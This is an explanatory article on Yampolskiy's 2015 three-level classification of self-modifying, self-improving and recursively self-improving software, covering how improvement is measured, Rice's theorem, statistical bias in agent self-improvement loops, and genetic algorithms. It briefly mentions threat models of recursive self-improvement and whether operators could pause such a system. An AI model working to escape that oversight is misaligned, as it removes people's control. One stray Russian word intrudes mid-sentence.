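# Self-modifying, self-improving and recursively self-improving software: the 2015 classification and its boundaries

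## What does the 2015 classification say?

Self-modifying software changes its own code or settings. Some of it changes only its appearance, some gets better at its job, and some might get better at improving itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted it into these three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still use them.

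A computer virus might re-encrypt itself every time it copies itself, so that each copy looks new to a virus scanner. This is self-modification without improvement, because the virus does the same damage as before. A delivery company's routing program might try small variations of its own settings every night and keep whichever gave the shortest routes. This is weak self-improvement, because the routes get better but the procedure for trying variations stays the same. A program that wrote its own successors, each better than the last at writing the next, would show recursive self-improvement (RSI), or strong self-improvement. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

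### Code, algorithms and agents

Source code is the text of instructions that a programmer writes and a computer carries out. An algorithm is the method those instructions express, and the same algorithm can be written in many different ways. For example, a program can look up a name in an alphabetical list of a million names by reading from the top, which takes up to a million comparisons. It can also open the list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes at most twenty. These are two different algorithms. Renaming every variable in the first program, or translating it into another programming language, changes its source code but not its algorithm, so it still takes up to a million comparisons.

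Today's AI systems complicate the classification because much of what determines their behaviour is not source code that anybody wrote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Most such agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Training sets the model's weights, the very many numbers that determine what text it produces. The prompt is the input text that tells the model what to do. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and stopping after it answers one prompt.

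The scaffold is everything that turns this model into an agent. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) say their own scaffold contains a fixed prompt that precedes every call to the model, code that passes the model's requests to tools, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. They also call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face prefers to use "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, but acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model.

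The broad sense is more useful for sorting self-made changes, because an agent can rewrite any part of its scaffold without changing its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, represents a scaffold improvement as a change from Σ*ₜ* to Σ*ₜ₊₁* with θ*ₜ₊₁* = θ*ₜ*, where Σ is the scaffold, θ the weights and *t* the round of improvement. Yampolskiy's levels predate such agents, and he wrote them with source code in mind.

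### The three levels

Yampolskiy classifies software by the degree of self-modification it involves. At the lowest level, which he calls self-modification, the software changes its own code without improving. Programmers use this to stop competitors from reverse-engineering a product or to get a virus past detection software. His examples include polymorphic code, which typically re-encrypts the same program under a new key, and metamorphic code, which rewrites the program into different instructions with the same effect. These techniques are meant to change how the code looks to someone trying to understand it, without altering the underlying algorithm.

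Weak self-improvement, which Yampolskiy also calls self-adaptation, fits a program more closely to its users and surroundings. His standard example is the genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of candidate settings and scores each with a fitness function, which measures how well the candidate does the job. It then discards the low scorers, recombines and randomly alters the high scorers, and scores the new population. Genetic programming applies the same cycle to pieces of program code. Yampolskiy adds the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that a self-improving system will tend to move resources from subsystems where an extra unit of resources gains little to those where it gains more.

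All of this can raise performance, but Yampolskiy thinks it is unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable, and the gains shrink once the easy ones are gone. He calls this "non-recursive optimization", a term from the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for an arrangement in which one component optimises another. Surprisingly, he also discusses metalearning, or learning to learn, at this level.

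Recursive self-improvement is the only level at which software could repeatedly replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach. Each new version should also be better at optimising the versions that follow. Adding resources does not qualify, because a system that buys more memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself. A system that engineers a faster type of memory might qualify. The core of the definition is that the improver, the part that proposes, tests and keeps changes, must also improve.

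Yampolskiy applies "weak" and "strong" to self-improvement, and his weak self-improvement is not recursive. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) restate the classification with "Weak RSI" as the middle level and "Strong RSI" as the top one, and they place virtually all current language models and agents in the middle. A reader who takes "Weak RSI" literally will think that a mild form of recursive improvement already exists, but by the 2015 definitions it does not.

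### Divisions within recursive self-improvement

Yampolskiy then divides RSI itself, beginning with the number of improvements a system can make. The simplest system makes a single fundamental improvement. Others might make many before they reach some upper bound, and he leaves open whether an infinite series is possible. The one-improvement case fits awkwardly with his own definition of RSI, in which he emphasizes replacing the algorithm repeatedly. A program that can do this only once has improved itself, but it is hard to say what is recursive about it. This case is probably best read as the limiting case of the scale.

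He also divides RSI by how a system finds its improvements. One approach is exhaustive search, which considers every possible string of source code up to some length and selects one that provably performs better. If a better program exists within the limit, the search will find it. But there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so a program of 100 eight-bit characters is one of 2⁸⁰⁰ candidates, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, which is more than any computer could check. Yampolskiy calls the method optimal in theory and infeasible in practice. He counts the Gödel machine among its variants. This is a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

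The alternative is engineering, in which the system has enough scientific competence to design and test its own replacement, much as a human research team would. This avoids the astronomical search, but it requires a system to deliberately invent another system more capable than itself, which nobody had shown to be possible in 2015. Yampolskiy calls this the fundamental open problem of RSI research.

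The classification also divides RSI into direct and indirect forms. In direct RSI, the system makes all the modifications itself. In indirect RSI, it makes them together with people or other artificial systems. Yampolskiy saw a limited form of human-machine collaboration already under way in 2015, with computer scientists building better AI software using tools that were themselves improving. But he did not call this self-improvement, because the scientists were part of the process and were not being enhanced. This leaves the status of ordinary AI research unclear, since it resembles indirect RSI in every respect except that the people involved are not enhanced.

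*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises collaboration. It describes recursive improvement as a process that can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and that does not require one AI to rewrite itself. The key feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Yampolskiy's scheme would classify most such operations as indirect.

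He ends with a handful of properties that an RSI system either has or lacks:

- whether it can guarantee never to become less intelligent, even temporarily, on the way to a better design
- whether some of its code, such as its encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, has to stay the same from generation to generation
- whether it can improve in isolation, or needs the internet, people or other AI systems
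- whether its operators can pause the process at any point, for as long as they choose

### From the February text to the July text

The classification exists in two versions. The first, from February 2015, is in a long paper that also covers the limits of RSI and a conjecture that all such systems would converge on one design. Yampolskiy divided this material between two shorter papers for a conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin that July. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, the one usually cited, contains the levels. It gives each level a numbered heading and puts the divisions of RSI in their own section, but describes the levels in exactly the same words as the February paper.

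In the opening pages of the February text, Yampolskiy explained what he meant by improvement (greater speed, lower memory use, fewer errors), described RSI as getting better at getting better, and asked what "self" could refer to in a program that replaces most of its own code. In July he moved all three passages to the companion paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, where they introduce the arguments against RSI. The July classification therefore distinguishes three levels by whether and how software improves, without explaining what improvement is.

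In July, Yampolskiy also added a paragraph on Schmidhuber's early work and two sentences directly after the list of levels. In those sentences, he notes that recursive improvement is a subset of improvement, which is a subset of modification, but says he will treat the three as separate classes.

The University of Louisville, Yampolskiy's employer, lists the July paper, *Analysis of types of self-improving software*, in its repository with the line "This paper has been withdrawn" and gives no reason. The line almost certainly refers only to the repository's copy. The repository's software leaves a shortened record and a withdrawal notice whenever an administrator removes a posted item, according to Digital Commons' *Hiding, Excluding, and Withdrawing Content*. The identical sentence appears at another university on the record of a library leaflet, Dandridge's *Flyer for eCommons*. The publisher,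 Springer, sells *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015) with no retraction notice on its page.

### Nested or separate?

Let *M* be all software that modifies itself, *I* all software that improves itself, and *R* all software that improves itself recursively. Yampolskiy's remark about subsets amounts to *R* ⊂ *I* ⊂ *M*. Treating the levels as separate classes instead gives *M* without *I*, *I* without *R*, and *R*. A recursively self-improving program therefore belongs to all three sets but only one of the separate classes.

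| Program | If the levels are nested | If the levels are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Virus that re-encrypts itself | Modification | Modification |
| Program that rewrites its own search method and becomes slower | Modification | Modification, though it is not disguise and the algorithm did change |
| Routing program that tunes its own settings | Modification and improvement | Weak self-improvement |
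| Program whose successors are ever better at writing successors | Modification, improvement and recursive improvement | Recursive self-improvement |

The slower program is hard to classify. Yampolskiy describes self-modification as bringing no improvement and leaving the algorithm unchanged. Both are true of a virus, but a failed attempt at improvement changes the algorithm without making the program better. On the nested reading this is not a problem, because *M* contains every self-made change, good or bad. On the separate reading, the lowest level has to include whatever fails to qualify for the higher ones, so his description of it as camouflage covers only some of its contents.

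Yet his descriptions make sense only if the classes are read as separate. The statement that self-modification does not produce improvement is false of *M*, which includes all the improving programs, but true by definition of *M* without *I*. If diminishing returns were a feature of all of *I*, they would also apply to its subset *R*. But in the February text Yampolskiy reports the theory that a true RSI system escapes them, so they can only describe *I* without *R*. Some claims do apply to all three classes. He points out that a proof of a program's correctness applies to one particular source code, so changing the code requires a new proof, whether the program is a virus or a superintelligence.

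The choice also affects what an investigator has to show. To place a program in *I*, the investigator only has to show that it improved itself. To call it *weak* in the exclusive sense, the investigator must also show that its way of improving did not get better. That negative claim is much harder to support, since a short experiment may have ended before any such gain appeared. A single system can also do several things, such as disguising its code at one time and tuning its settings at another. If the levels are nested, it belongs to every set whose condition it meets, but if they are separate, a rule is needed to choose between them. The rule is presumably that the highest level counts, but Yampolskiy does not state one.

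Zhang and colleagues mix the nested and exclusive readings of the levels, apparently without noticing. They define the lowest level as change "without necessarily improving performance", which also covers programs that do improve, so that level is nested. The middle level is exclusive because it requires a fixed algorithmic framework, which rules out recursive improvement.

The nesting is also not quite as "easy to see" as Yampolskiy supposes, because *R* lies inside *I* only if a better improver counts as an improvement in itself. A system might spend a month rebuilding its improver and end up better at improving itself but slightly worse at its ordinary tasks. Measured by those tasks, it would temporarily be in *R* but outside *I*. Yampolskiy allows for something close to this, since his list of properties that an RSI system may or may not have includes a guarantee against temporary losses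 of intelligence.

### Where the levels came from, and their purpose

Yampolskiy traces the idea of recursive improvement to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and educating it, rather than writing an adult mind outright. He then quotes three authors whose statements he dates to 1966. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. The mathematician John von Neumann held that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive.

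Von Neumann's 1966 book was published posthumously. Zhang and colleagues trace his thinking on the subject to the late 1940s, before Turing's proposal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that Good's version was about machines helping to design more capable successors and did not require any program to rewrite its own code. Yampolskiy narrowed the subject by framing it as software that modifies itself.

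Much of the vocabulary came from Yudkowsky, including "seed AI", the program from which recursive self-improvement would start. Zhang and colleagues also credit him with defining recursive self-improvement by growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance. The boundary between Yampolskiy's upper two levels follows that definition closely.

The 2015 paper can be read either way on whether a learned learning algorithm counts as RSI or as weak self-improvement. In the paragraph added in July, Yampolskiy credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for RSI, starting with a 1987 thesis in which genetic programming works on itself to evolve better genetic programming. The same paragraph includes a neural network, built in 2001 by Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter, that learned an excellent learning algorithm for the narrow domain of quadratic functions.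 Yet two pages earlier the paper calls RSI purely theoretical and classifies learning to learn as weak self-improvement. The passages would be consistent if these programs had a recursive design but did not sustain recursive gains, though Yampolskiy does not say this.

He may not have been much concerned with that line. He said he aimed to define the notions precisely and investigate the types systematically, but he considered self-modifying and self-improving software common and already well understood, and after describing them he turned "exclusively" to RSI. He used the lower levels mainly to distinguish RSI from other software. He wanted to work out how RSI software would behave before anyone had built it, and what that meant for safety, including whether its goals would survive repeated rewriting and whether anyone could stop it. A few clear examples of each lower level were enough for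 that purpose, and he gave no procedure for deciding doubtful cases.

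## When is a self-made change an improvement?

The lowest boundary in the 2015 classification separates changes that improve a program from changes that do not. Yampolskiy's examples of changes that improve nothing are all ways of hiding code, but a virus that re-encrypts itself and so stays hidden for longer is arguably a better virus. Judging whether a change is an improvement requires knowing what the program is for, how to measure its success, and whether the measured gain is real.

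### How code rewrites itself

Self-modifying code changes its own instructions while it runs. It can do this because a running program's instructions are stored in the computer's memory, and programs can write to memory. The term usually covers only deliberate changes, so a program that overwrites part of itself because of a bug does not count.

Polymorphic code, a narrower technique, keeps the program's main body encrypted, with a short decryption routine in front. Each time the program copies itself, a component called the polymorphic engine changes both the encryption and the decryption routine. A virus scanner that searches for a known sequence of bytes then finds neither the old encrypted body nor the old routine, although the decrypted body is the same every time.

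Metamorphic code changes the body itself. It translates its own instructions into an intermediate form, alters them in ways that do not affect the result, and translates them back. It might insert instructions that do nothing, swap two independent steps, or compute 6 − 2 where the previous copy computed 3 + 1. It also rewrites the part that does the rewriting, so no part of the program looks as it did. The rewriter changes in every generation but never gets better at rewriting, so a program can apply its method of change to itself without coming close to recursive self-improvement.

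Yampolskiy's claim that these techniques leave the algorithm unchanged is nearly right for polymorphic and metamorphic code. The disguise has to preserve what the program does, or the virus stops working. However, preserving the results doesn't require preserving the algorithm, since two quite different algorithms can find the same name in the same list. A polymorphic virus also adds a step before the original algorithm, because it has to decrypt itself before it can start.

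*A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* (Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey, 2009) shows how to rewrite self-modifying programs as programs that do not modify themselves, so self-modification adds nothing to what programs can compute. Yampolskiy cites the paper when he says that these techniques change only how code looks, and the result supports him. But it applies equally to self-modifying programs that get better at their tasks, so it cannot separate the first level of his classification, self-modification, from the second, self-improvement.

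### Rewriting code to make it faster

Programmers have often written self-modifying code for speed. Suppose a routine reads records from a file and has to open the file before the first read. An ordinary version checks on every call whether the file is already open. A self-modifying version starts with an instruction that does nothing. On the first call, the program opens the file and overwrites the empty instruction with a jump past the opening step. This saves one instruction per record but adds one for the overwriting, so reading a file of a million records takes 999,999 fewer instructions.

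Early programmers used such tricks because memory was scarce and computers were slow, but the practice continues. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patches its own instructions when it starts up. This lets the same copy of the kernel use the newer instructions of whichever processor it runs on, or work around that processor's faults.

Yampolskiy describes the second level as optimising or customising a product for the environment it runs in, which the Linux kernel does. But he lists self-modifying code among the first-level techniques, whose "sole purpose", he says, is to change how the code looks. That is true of techniques that disguise code, but not of all self-modifying code.

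The programmer planned every one of these overwrites in advance, so one could argue that the programmer made the improvements. The programmer of a genetic algorithm also decides in advance what the program may change and how it scores the results, but nobody knows beforehand which settings the algorithm will end up with. Self-improvement could reasonably be limited to programs whose final settings nobody knows in advance, but Yampolskiy drew the line elsewhere.

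### When disguise is a gain

Software protection specialists treat some ways of disguising code as better than others. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* describes a common understanding of what to evaluate and lists four qualities. Roughly, potency is how much harder the code becomes for a person to understand, resilience is how well it resists automatic tools that try to undo the disguise, stealth is how well the disguised parts blend in, and cost is how much the disguise slows the program down.

 

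By these standards, a program that makes itself harder to analyse has improved, even if it does its ordinary work no better. The gain is hard to measure. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) reports that the field has no universally accepted way to measure protection, because attackers have so many routes to their goal. Mavrogiannopoulos, Kisserli and Preneel (2011), whose taxonomy of self-modifying code Yampolskiy cites, say that the technique gives no provable level of protection, but that people generally assume it makes attacks take more resources. They set out to quantify that increase.

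For a virus, the answer also depends on whether one compares a new copy with an earlier copy as it is now or as it was when new. Suppose scanners learn to recognise each copy a week after it appears. Today's copy is then much better hidden than last week's copy is now, but no better hidden than last week's copy was when it was new. If this continues for a year, the virus improves on its predecessor every week but ends up as well hidden as it was at the start.

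### Mechanism and effect

The first level runs together two separate things. Rewriting code is a mechanism, and bringing no gain is an effect. Either can occur without the other:

| | Better | No better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewrites its own instructions** | Kernel that adapts itself to the processor | Virus that re-encrypts itself, judged by the damage it does | Program that introduces a bug into itself |
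| **Changes only its settings** | Routing program that finds shorter routes | Routing program that switches between two equally good settings | Routing program that tunes itself on a holiday week and then plans longer routes |

Yampolskiy's description of the first level fits only the virus. His definition of the second level covers both programs in the "better" column. The programs in the last column fit neither level, although elsewhere in the paper he worries about harmful changes. He argues that bugs that do no immediate damage are hard to detect and might build up over generations until the program breaks down or starts to misjudge the quality of its successors.

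Harmful self-changes are common in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they would have replaced. Changes to a model's weights can also do harm. In model collapse, for example, models deteriorate after training on model-generated text.

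*PACE* (2026), which tests rules for accepting self-made changes, calls an accepted change "false" if accuracy on a separate, larger set of problems does not rise, and "harmful" if that accuracy falls. A change that leaves accuracy the same is therefore false but not harmful. This division is better than the 2015 description of the first level because it depends only on a change's effect.

### What one can measure

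Speed and memory use are the easiest things to compare when both versions give the same answers. One runs both on the same inputs and records the time and memory each takes. The two measures can conflict, since a program can often save time by using more memory to store results it would otherwise recompute.

When the old and new versions give different answers, one can count errors or measure how far each answer is from the best possible one. If the shortest delivery route is 100 kilometres and the program finds one of 110, its route is 10 per cent longer than the optimum. A new version that finds a route of 105 kilometres halves the gap. For large problems nobody may know the optimum, but one can still compare the two versions' answers.

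Yampolskiy allows comparisons of error rates and closeness to the optimum only while the algorithm stays "functionally equivalent" from one generation to the next, by which he presumably means that the versions do the same job. Taken literally, the condition would leave nothing to compare, because programs that always give the same answers also make the same errors.

Yampolskiy also distinguishes improvements by complexity, the way a program's work grows with the size of its input. A simple sorting method takes about *n*² steps to sort *n* items, and a better one takes about *n* log₂ *n*. For a million items, the simple method takes about a trillion steps and the better one about 20 million. He calls an improvement "linear" if both algorithms belong to the same complexity class and "fundamental" if they belong to different ones. His example of different classes is P and NP. P contains the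 problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly.

This division is too coarse. Both sorting methods run in polynomial time, so switching from one to the other would count as only a linear improvement, even though it makes the program 50,000 times faster on a million items and the advantage grows with longer lists. P and NP also classify problems rather than algorithms, so a program cannot move sorting into another class by rewriting itself. It can find an algorithm whose work grows more slowly, and that rate of growth is a more useful measure.

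Even the rate of growth doesn't always show which version is better, because it leaves out constant factors, as Yampolskiy warns. Suppose the old version takes *n*² steps to process *n* items and the new one takes 1,000*n*. The change cuts the number of steps from 25 million to 5 million for a company with 5,000 items, but raises it from 40,000 to 200,000 for a company with 200 items, making the program five times slower.

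Yampolskiy reports a formal definition of improvement by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. A goal is a function *G* that gives every output a number, and *P*(*t*) is the output of program *P* after time *t*. Program *Q* improves on *P* if both have the goal *G*, if *G*(*Q*(*t*)) > *G*(*P*(*t*)) at some time *t*, and if *P* never overtakes *Q* after that. (This is presumably the intended last condition; a misprint in Yampolskiy's paper makes it contradict the one before it.) The definition is precise because *G* reduces success to a single number. If a program has several jobs, somebody first has to decide how to combine its performance on them into that number.

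### Chess against poker

Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, a difficulty he calls the "multidimensionality of optimization". Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) describes chess as relying on reasoning, and poker as a test of managing risk when the opponents' cards are hidden. A change that made a program assume its opponent always has the best possible reply might help it at chess but make it far too cautious at poker.

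Suppose version A scores 60 out of 100 at chess and 50 at poker. It rewrites itself into version B, which scores 70 at chess and 44 at poker. Let *w* be the weight on chess and 1 − *w* the weight on poker. The overall scores are:

A = 60*w* + 50(1 − *w*)

B = 70*w* + 44(1 − *w*)

B − A = 10*w* − 6(1 − *w*) = 16*w* − 6

B is therefore better if *w* is more than 6/16, or 0.375, and worse if it is less.

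| Weight on chess | Version A | Version B | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52.5 | 50.5 | Worse by 2 |
| 0.375 | 53.75 | 53.75 | No difference |
| 0.5 | 55 | 57 | Better by 2 |
| 0.75 | 57.5 | 63.5 | Better by 6 |

The same rewrite counts as self-improvement, the second level, for someone who mostly plays chess, but it has no clear place in the classification for someone who mostly plays poker. The weight given to each game depends on what people want the program to do, not on the code of either version.

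The effect of equal weights depends on the scales of the scores. If the poker score were in chips won and the chess score in games won, their sum would depend almost entirely on poker. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, addresses this problem in a ranking of language-model agents over ten games. The method reduces every result to a comparison between two agents and estimates each agent's strength from who beat whom. It also balances the games so that one that produces many quick results cannot dominate the ranking. This solves the problem of scales, but balancing the games' influence is still a choice of weights, and so is choosing the ten games. Lanctot acknowledges the второй choice by scoring each game on the skills it requires, so that the games are selected deliberately.

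Whether one system is better than another can also depend on cost. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 language models played 20,000 hands of poker against each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, but it played only slightly better than Google's Gemini 3 Flash and cost much more per hand. Someone paying for every hand could reasonably prefer Gemini 3 Flash.

Yampolskiy goes further and says that no change is strictly an improvement, because every change trades a gain in one area for a loss in another. This claim is too strong. If a program calculates the same total twice and a rewrite removes the second calculation, it gives the same answers in less time and need not use more memory. One could count a change as an improvement only if it makes the program better in some respect and worse in none. This rule needs no weights, but it doesn't rank A and B, and a program with hundreds of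 tasks will rarely change without getting worse at one or more of them.

In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off within single sets of tasks. They studied agents that edit their own written instructions and keep any edit that raises their average score. Accepted edits broke as few as 2.5 per cent of the tasks the agent could already do on one benchmark, and as many as 42.8 per cent on another. Wang and colleagues instead score an edit as *w* − *λℓ*, where *w* is now the number of tasks it fixes, *ℓ* the number it breaks and *λ* the penalty for breaking one. An edit that fixes six tasks and breaks four scores +2 if *λ* is 1, and −2 if *λ* is 2. Someone whose business depends on the four broken tasks might set *λ* higher still.

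For general-purpose software, Yampolskiy suggests measuring intelligence over the distribution of all potential environments. This still requires weights, because the distribution determines how much each environment counts. He adds that the system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knew how to do in 2015.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a procedure cannot always determine whether a program meets it. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, concerns properties of what programs compute, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

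The chess example can be used to sketch the proof. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it beats version A at chess. For any program X, we could then write a new program that runs X until it finishes and then plays chess exactly like version B, which beats A. The new program beats A if X finishes, but never makes a move if X runs for ever. Checking whether the new program beats A would therefore tell us whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

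*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that Rice's theorem does not make every particular case undecidable. People often prove things about particular programs, for instance that a sorting routine always returns its items in order. Yampolskiy overstates the theorem when he writes as if it made any arbitrarily chosen program impossible to test for a property such as being very intelligent, though he also says that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

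The theorem also does not cover every question about a program. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can answer by running it for seven steps. Similarly, one can always determine which of two programs wins more games in a fixed tournament with a time limit on each move. Without the limit, a program that has not yet moved might move in the next second or never. Some questions about how programs run are also undecidable, and Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, discuss later results that extend Rice's theorem in that direction.

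A self-improving program can improve without a checker that works on every program, so Rice's theorem does not stop it. Like the Gödel machine, it can accept only those successors that it has proved to be better, though it will miss some better ones because it can't prove that they are. Metamorphic code relies on a similar restriction. No general procedure can tell whether two programs always give the same results, but a metamorphic engine uses only alterations that its author already knows will leave the results unchanged.

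### Luck in before-and-after comparisons

Proofs of improvement are rare for AI systems, so developers mostly rely on tests, and test scores vary by luck. If versions A and B can each solve 60 per cent of all tasks of some kind, the change from A to B made no difference on those tasks. When each version is tested on its own random sample of 100 tasks, the expected score is 60, with a standard deviation, or typical variation, of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is about 4.9 tasks. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 6.9 tasks, so B will beat A by five tasks or more about one time in four. A developer who sees 58 and then 63 could easily mistake the difference for progress. With 10,000 tasks per version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 percentage points, and a five-point lead is almost certainly real.

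If versions A and B attempt the same tasks, neither can score higher by getting easier ones. Only the tasks that one solves and the other misses then matter. Suppose B solves five tasks that A missed, and fails three that A solved. If each of those eight tasks were a coin toss, B would win at least five of them 36 per cent of the time, so this is very weak evidence that B is better. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Wang and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the mix of wins and losses matters as well as the net gain. For example, 54 wins and 46 losses also give a net gain of eight, but chance would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time.

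An unchanged model can appear to change. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same language model twice on 200 mathematics problems, using a setting that should make it always choose the most probable next piece of text. On the second test, it seemed to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. Most of the variation came from the server handling many requests together. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues instead sampled 128 answers to each problem and compared how often the model was right, it appeared to get worse on one problem and better on none.

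Self-improvement can add further variation between runs, because chance differences in early results affect what the system learns. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested agents that browse websites and save notes for later tasks. On a group of 180 tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without notes and 7.8 points apart with one of the note-taking methods. That method raised the average score on the full benchmark by 1.5 points, but the *p*-value was 0.23, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up 23 per cent of the time if the notes made no difference. The benchmark's usual order also happened to put easier tasks first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5.

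Choosing the best of several candidates introduces bias as well as random error. Suppose a program writes four new versions of itself, all of which would solve 60 per cent of tasks in the long run, and tests each on 16 tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will on average be about 13 points too high. The program keeps that version and records a large improvement that did not occur. With 256 tasks, the highest score would on average be about 3 points too high.

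Hu and Tang found errors of about this size in real loops, although their loops also reused the same test items from round to round. They checked the final instructions on held-out tasks, which the improvement procedure never uses. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In one experiment, which started from an already good instruction and used 16 items to choose the model's rewrites, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on held-out tasks fell by 2.2. Judged by its own records, this system had reached the second level. Controlled tests of improvers need held-out tasks for the same reason.

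One remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change, but the results are mixed. Wang and colleagues required a statistically reliable gain and limited how many tasks a change could break, and got the highest final score in all 20 of their combinations of model and benchmark. Hu and Tang found that, over whole runs, none of their stricter rules beat simply keeping whatever scored better. One rule lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on a question-sorting task because it rejected good changes along with lucky ones. The two studies used different tasks and rules, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. A strict rule probably helps most when good changes are rare and bad ones do lasting damage. To report progress, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and current versions on tasks not used to choose the changes. In their experiments, using 64 such tasks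 removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

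## Why does ordinary self-improvement level off?

Weak self-improvement usually slows down, even when every accepted change improves the program. One explanation is that the improver stays the same while the program it works on gets better. But gains also stop when a task has no better solution, and slow down when the remaining improvements are hard to find.

### A genetic algorithm, step by step

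Suppose a van can carry 100 kg, and a program has to choose which of six parcels to load for the highest total delivery fee.

| Parcel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 40 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Fee (£) | 50 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 15 |

The program writes each load as six digits, with a 1 for every parcel on the van and a 0 for every other parcel. It starts with four random loads. The fitness function gives each load its total fee, or zero if it weighs more than 100 kg:

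- 110000 (A and B) weighs 70 kg and scores £95.
- 001010 (C and E) weighs 45 kg and scores £65.
- 000101 (D and F) weighs 55 kg and scores £55.
- 101100 (A, C and D) weighs 110 kg and scores nothing.

The selection rule keeps the two best loads. Two variation rules then make new ones. Recombination joins the first half of one load to the second half of another, and mutation flips one digit at random. Joining 110 to 010 gives 110010, which is A, B and E, weighing 90 kg and earning £130. In a later round, a mutation adds F and brings the load to 100 kg and £145. No load earns more, because these four parcels have the highest fees per kilogram and fill the van.

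Useful mutations became rarer as the fee rose. When the best load was A and B, three of the six possible flips would have raised the fee. Once the load included E, only one would have, and now that the fee is £145, none can.

The fitness function, the selection rule and the variation rules stay as the programmer wrote them, so the thousandth round works like the first. The six-digit format doesn't change either, and it can't express a second trip. Genetic programming evolves pieces of code instead of digits, so it has far more possibilities to search. But Yampolskiy notes that it may need a highly modular programming language so that every altered program still runs, and the programmer chooses that language too.

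### One component optimises another

In the van program, the rules improve the loads, but a better load only provides a better starting point for the next one and never improves the rules themselves. Natural selection works in much the same way, since the genes it selects do not generally make natural selection work better. Yampolskiy calls this "non-recursive optimization", citing Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

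Most metalearning arguably belongs at the second level, even though a program that learns how to learn does improve an improver. Suppose a second program tries out different mutation rates for the van program and keeps whichever finds good loads fastest. The van program then gets better at improving loads, but nothing improves the second program, and once it has found the best mutation rate it can't help any further. A third program could tune the second, but nothing would tune the third, and the top layer stays fixed however many one adds.

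### A compiler applied to itself

An optimising compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can carry out, and is designed to make the resulting program faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code. Yampolskiy expects the first pass to make the compiler perhaps 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent. He expects a few more to bring it to a fixed point, where another pass changes nothing. If these percentages are cuts in running time, a compilation that took 100 seconds would take 80 after the first pass and 77.6 after the second.

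The figures are illustrative, as Yampolskiy names no compiler and reports no measurement. But he does cite Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), which argues that superhuman intelligence cannot arise in a closed system and can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. A compiler that works only on its own source code is an almost completely closed system.

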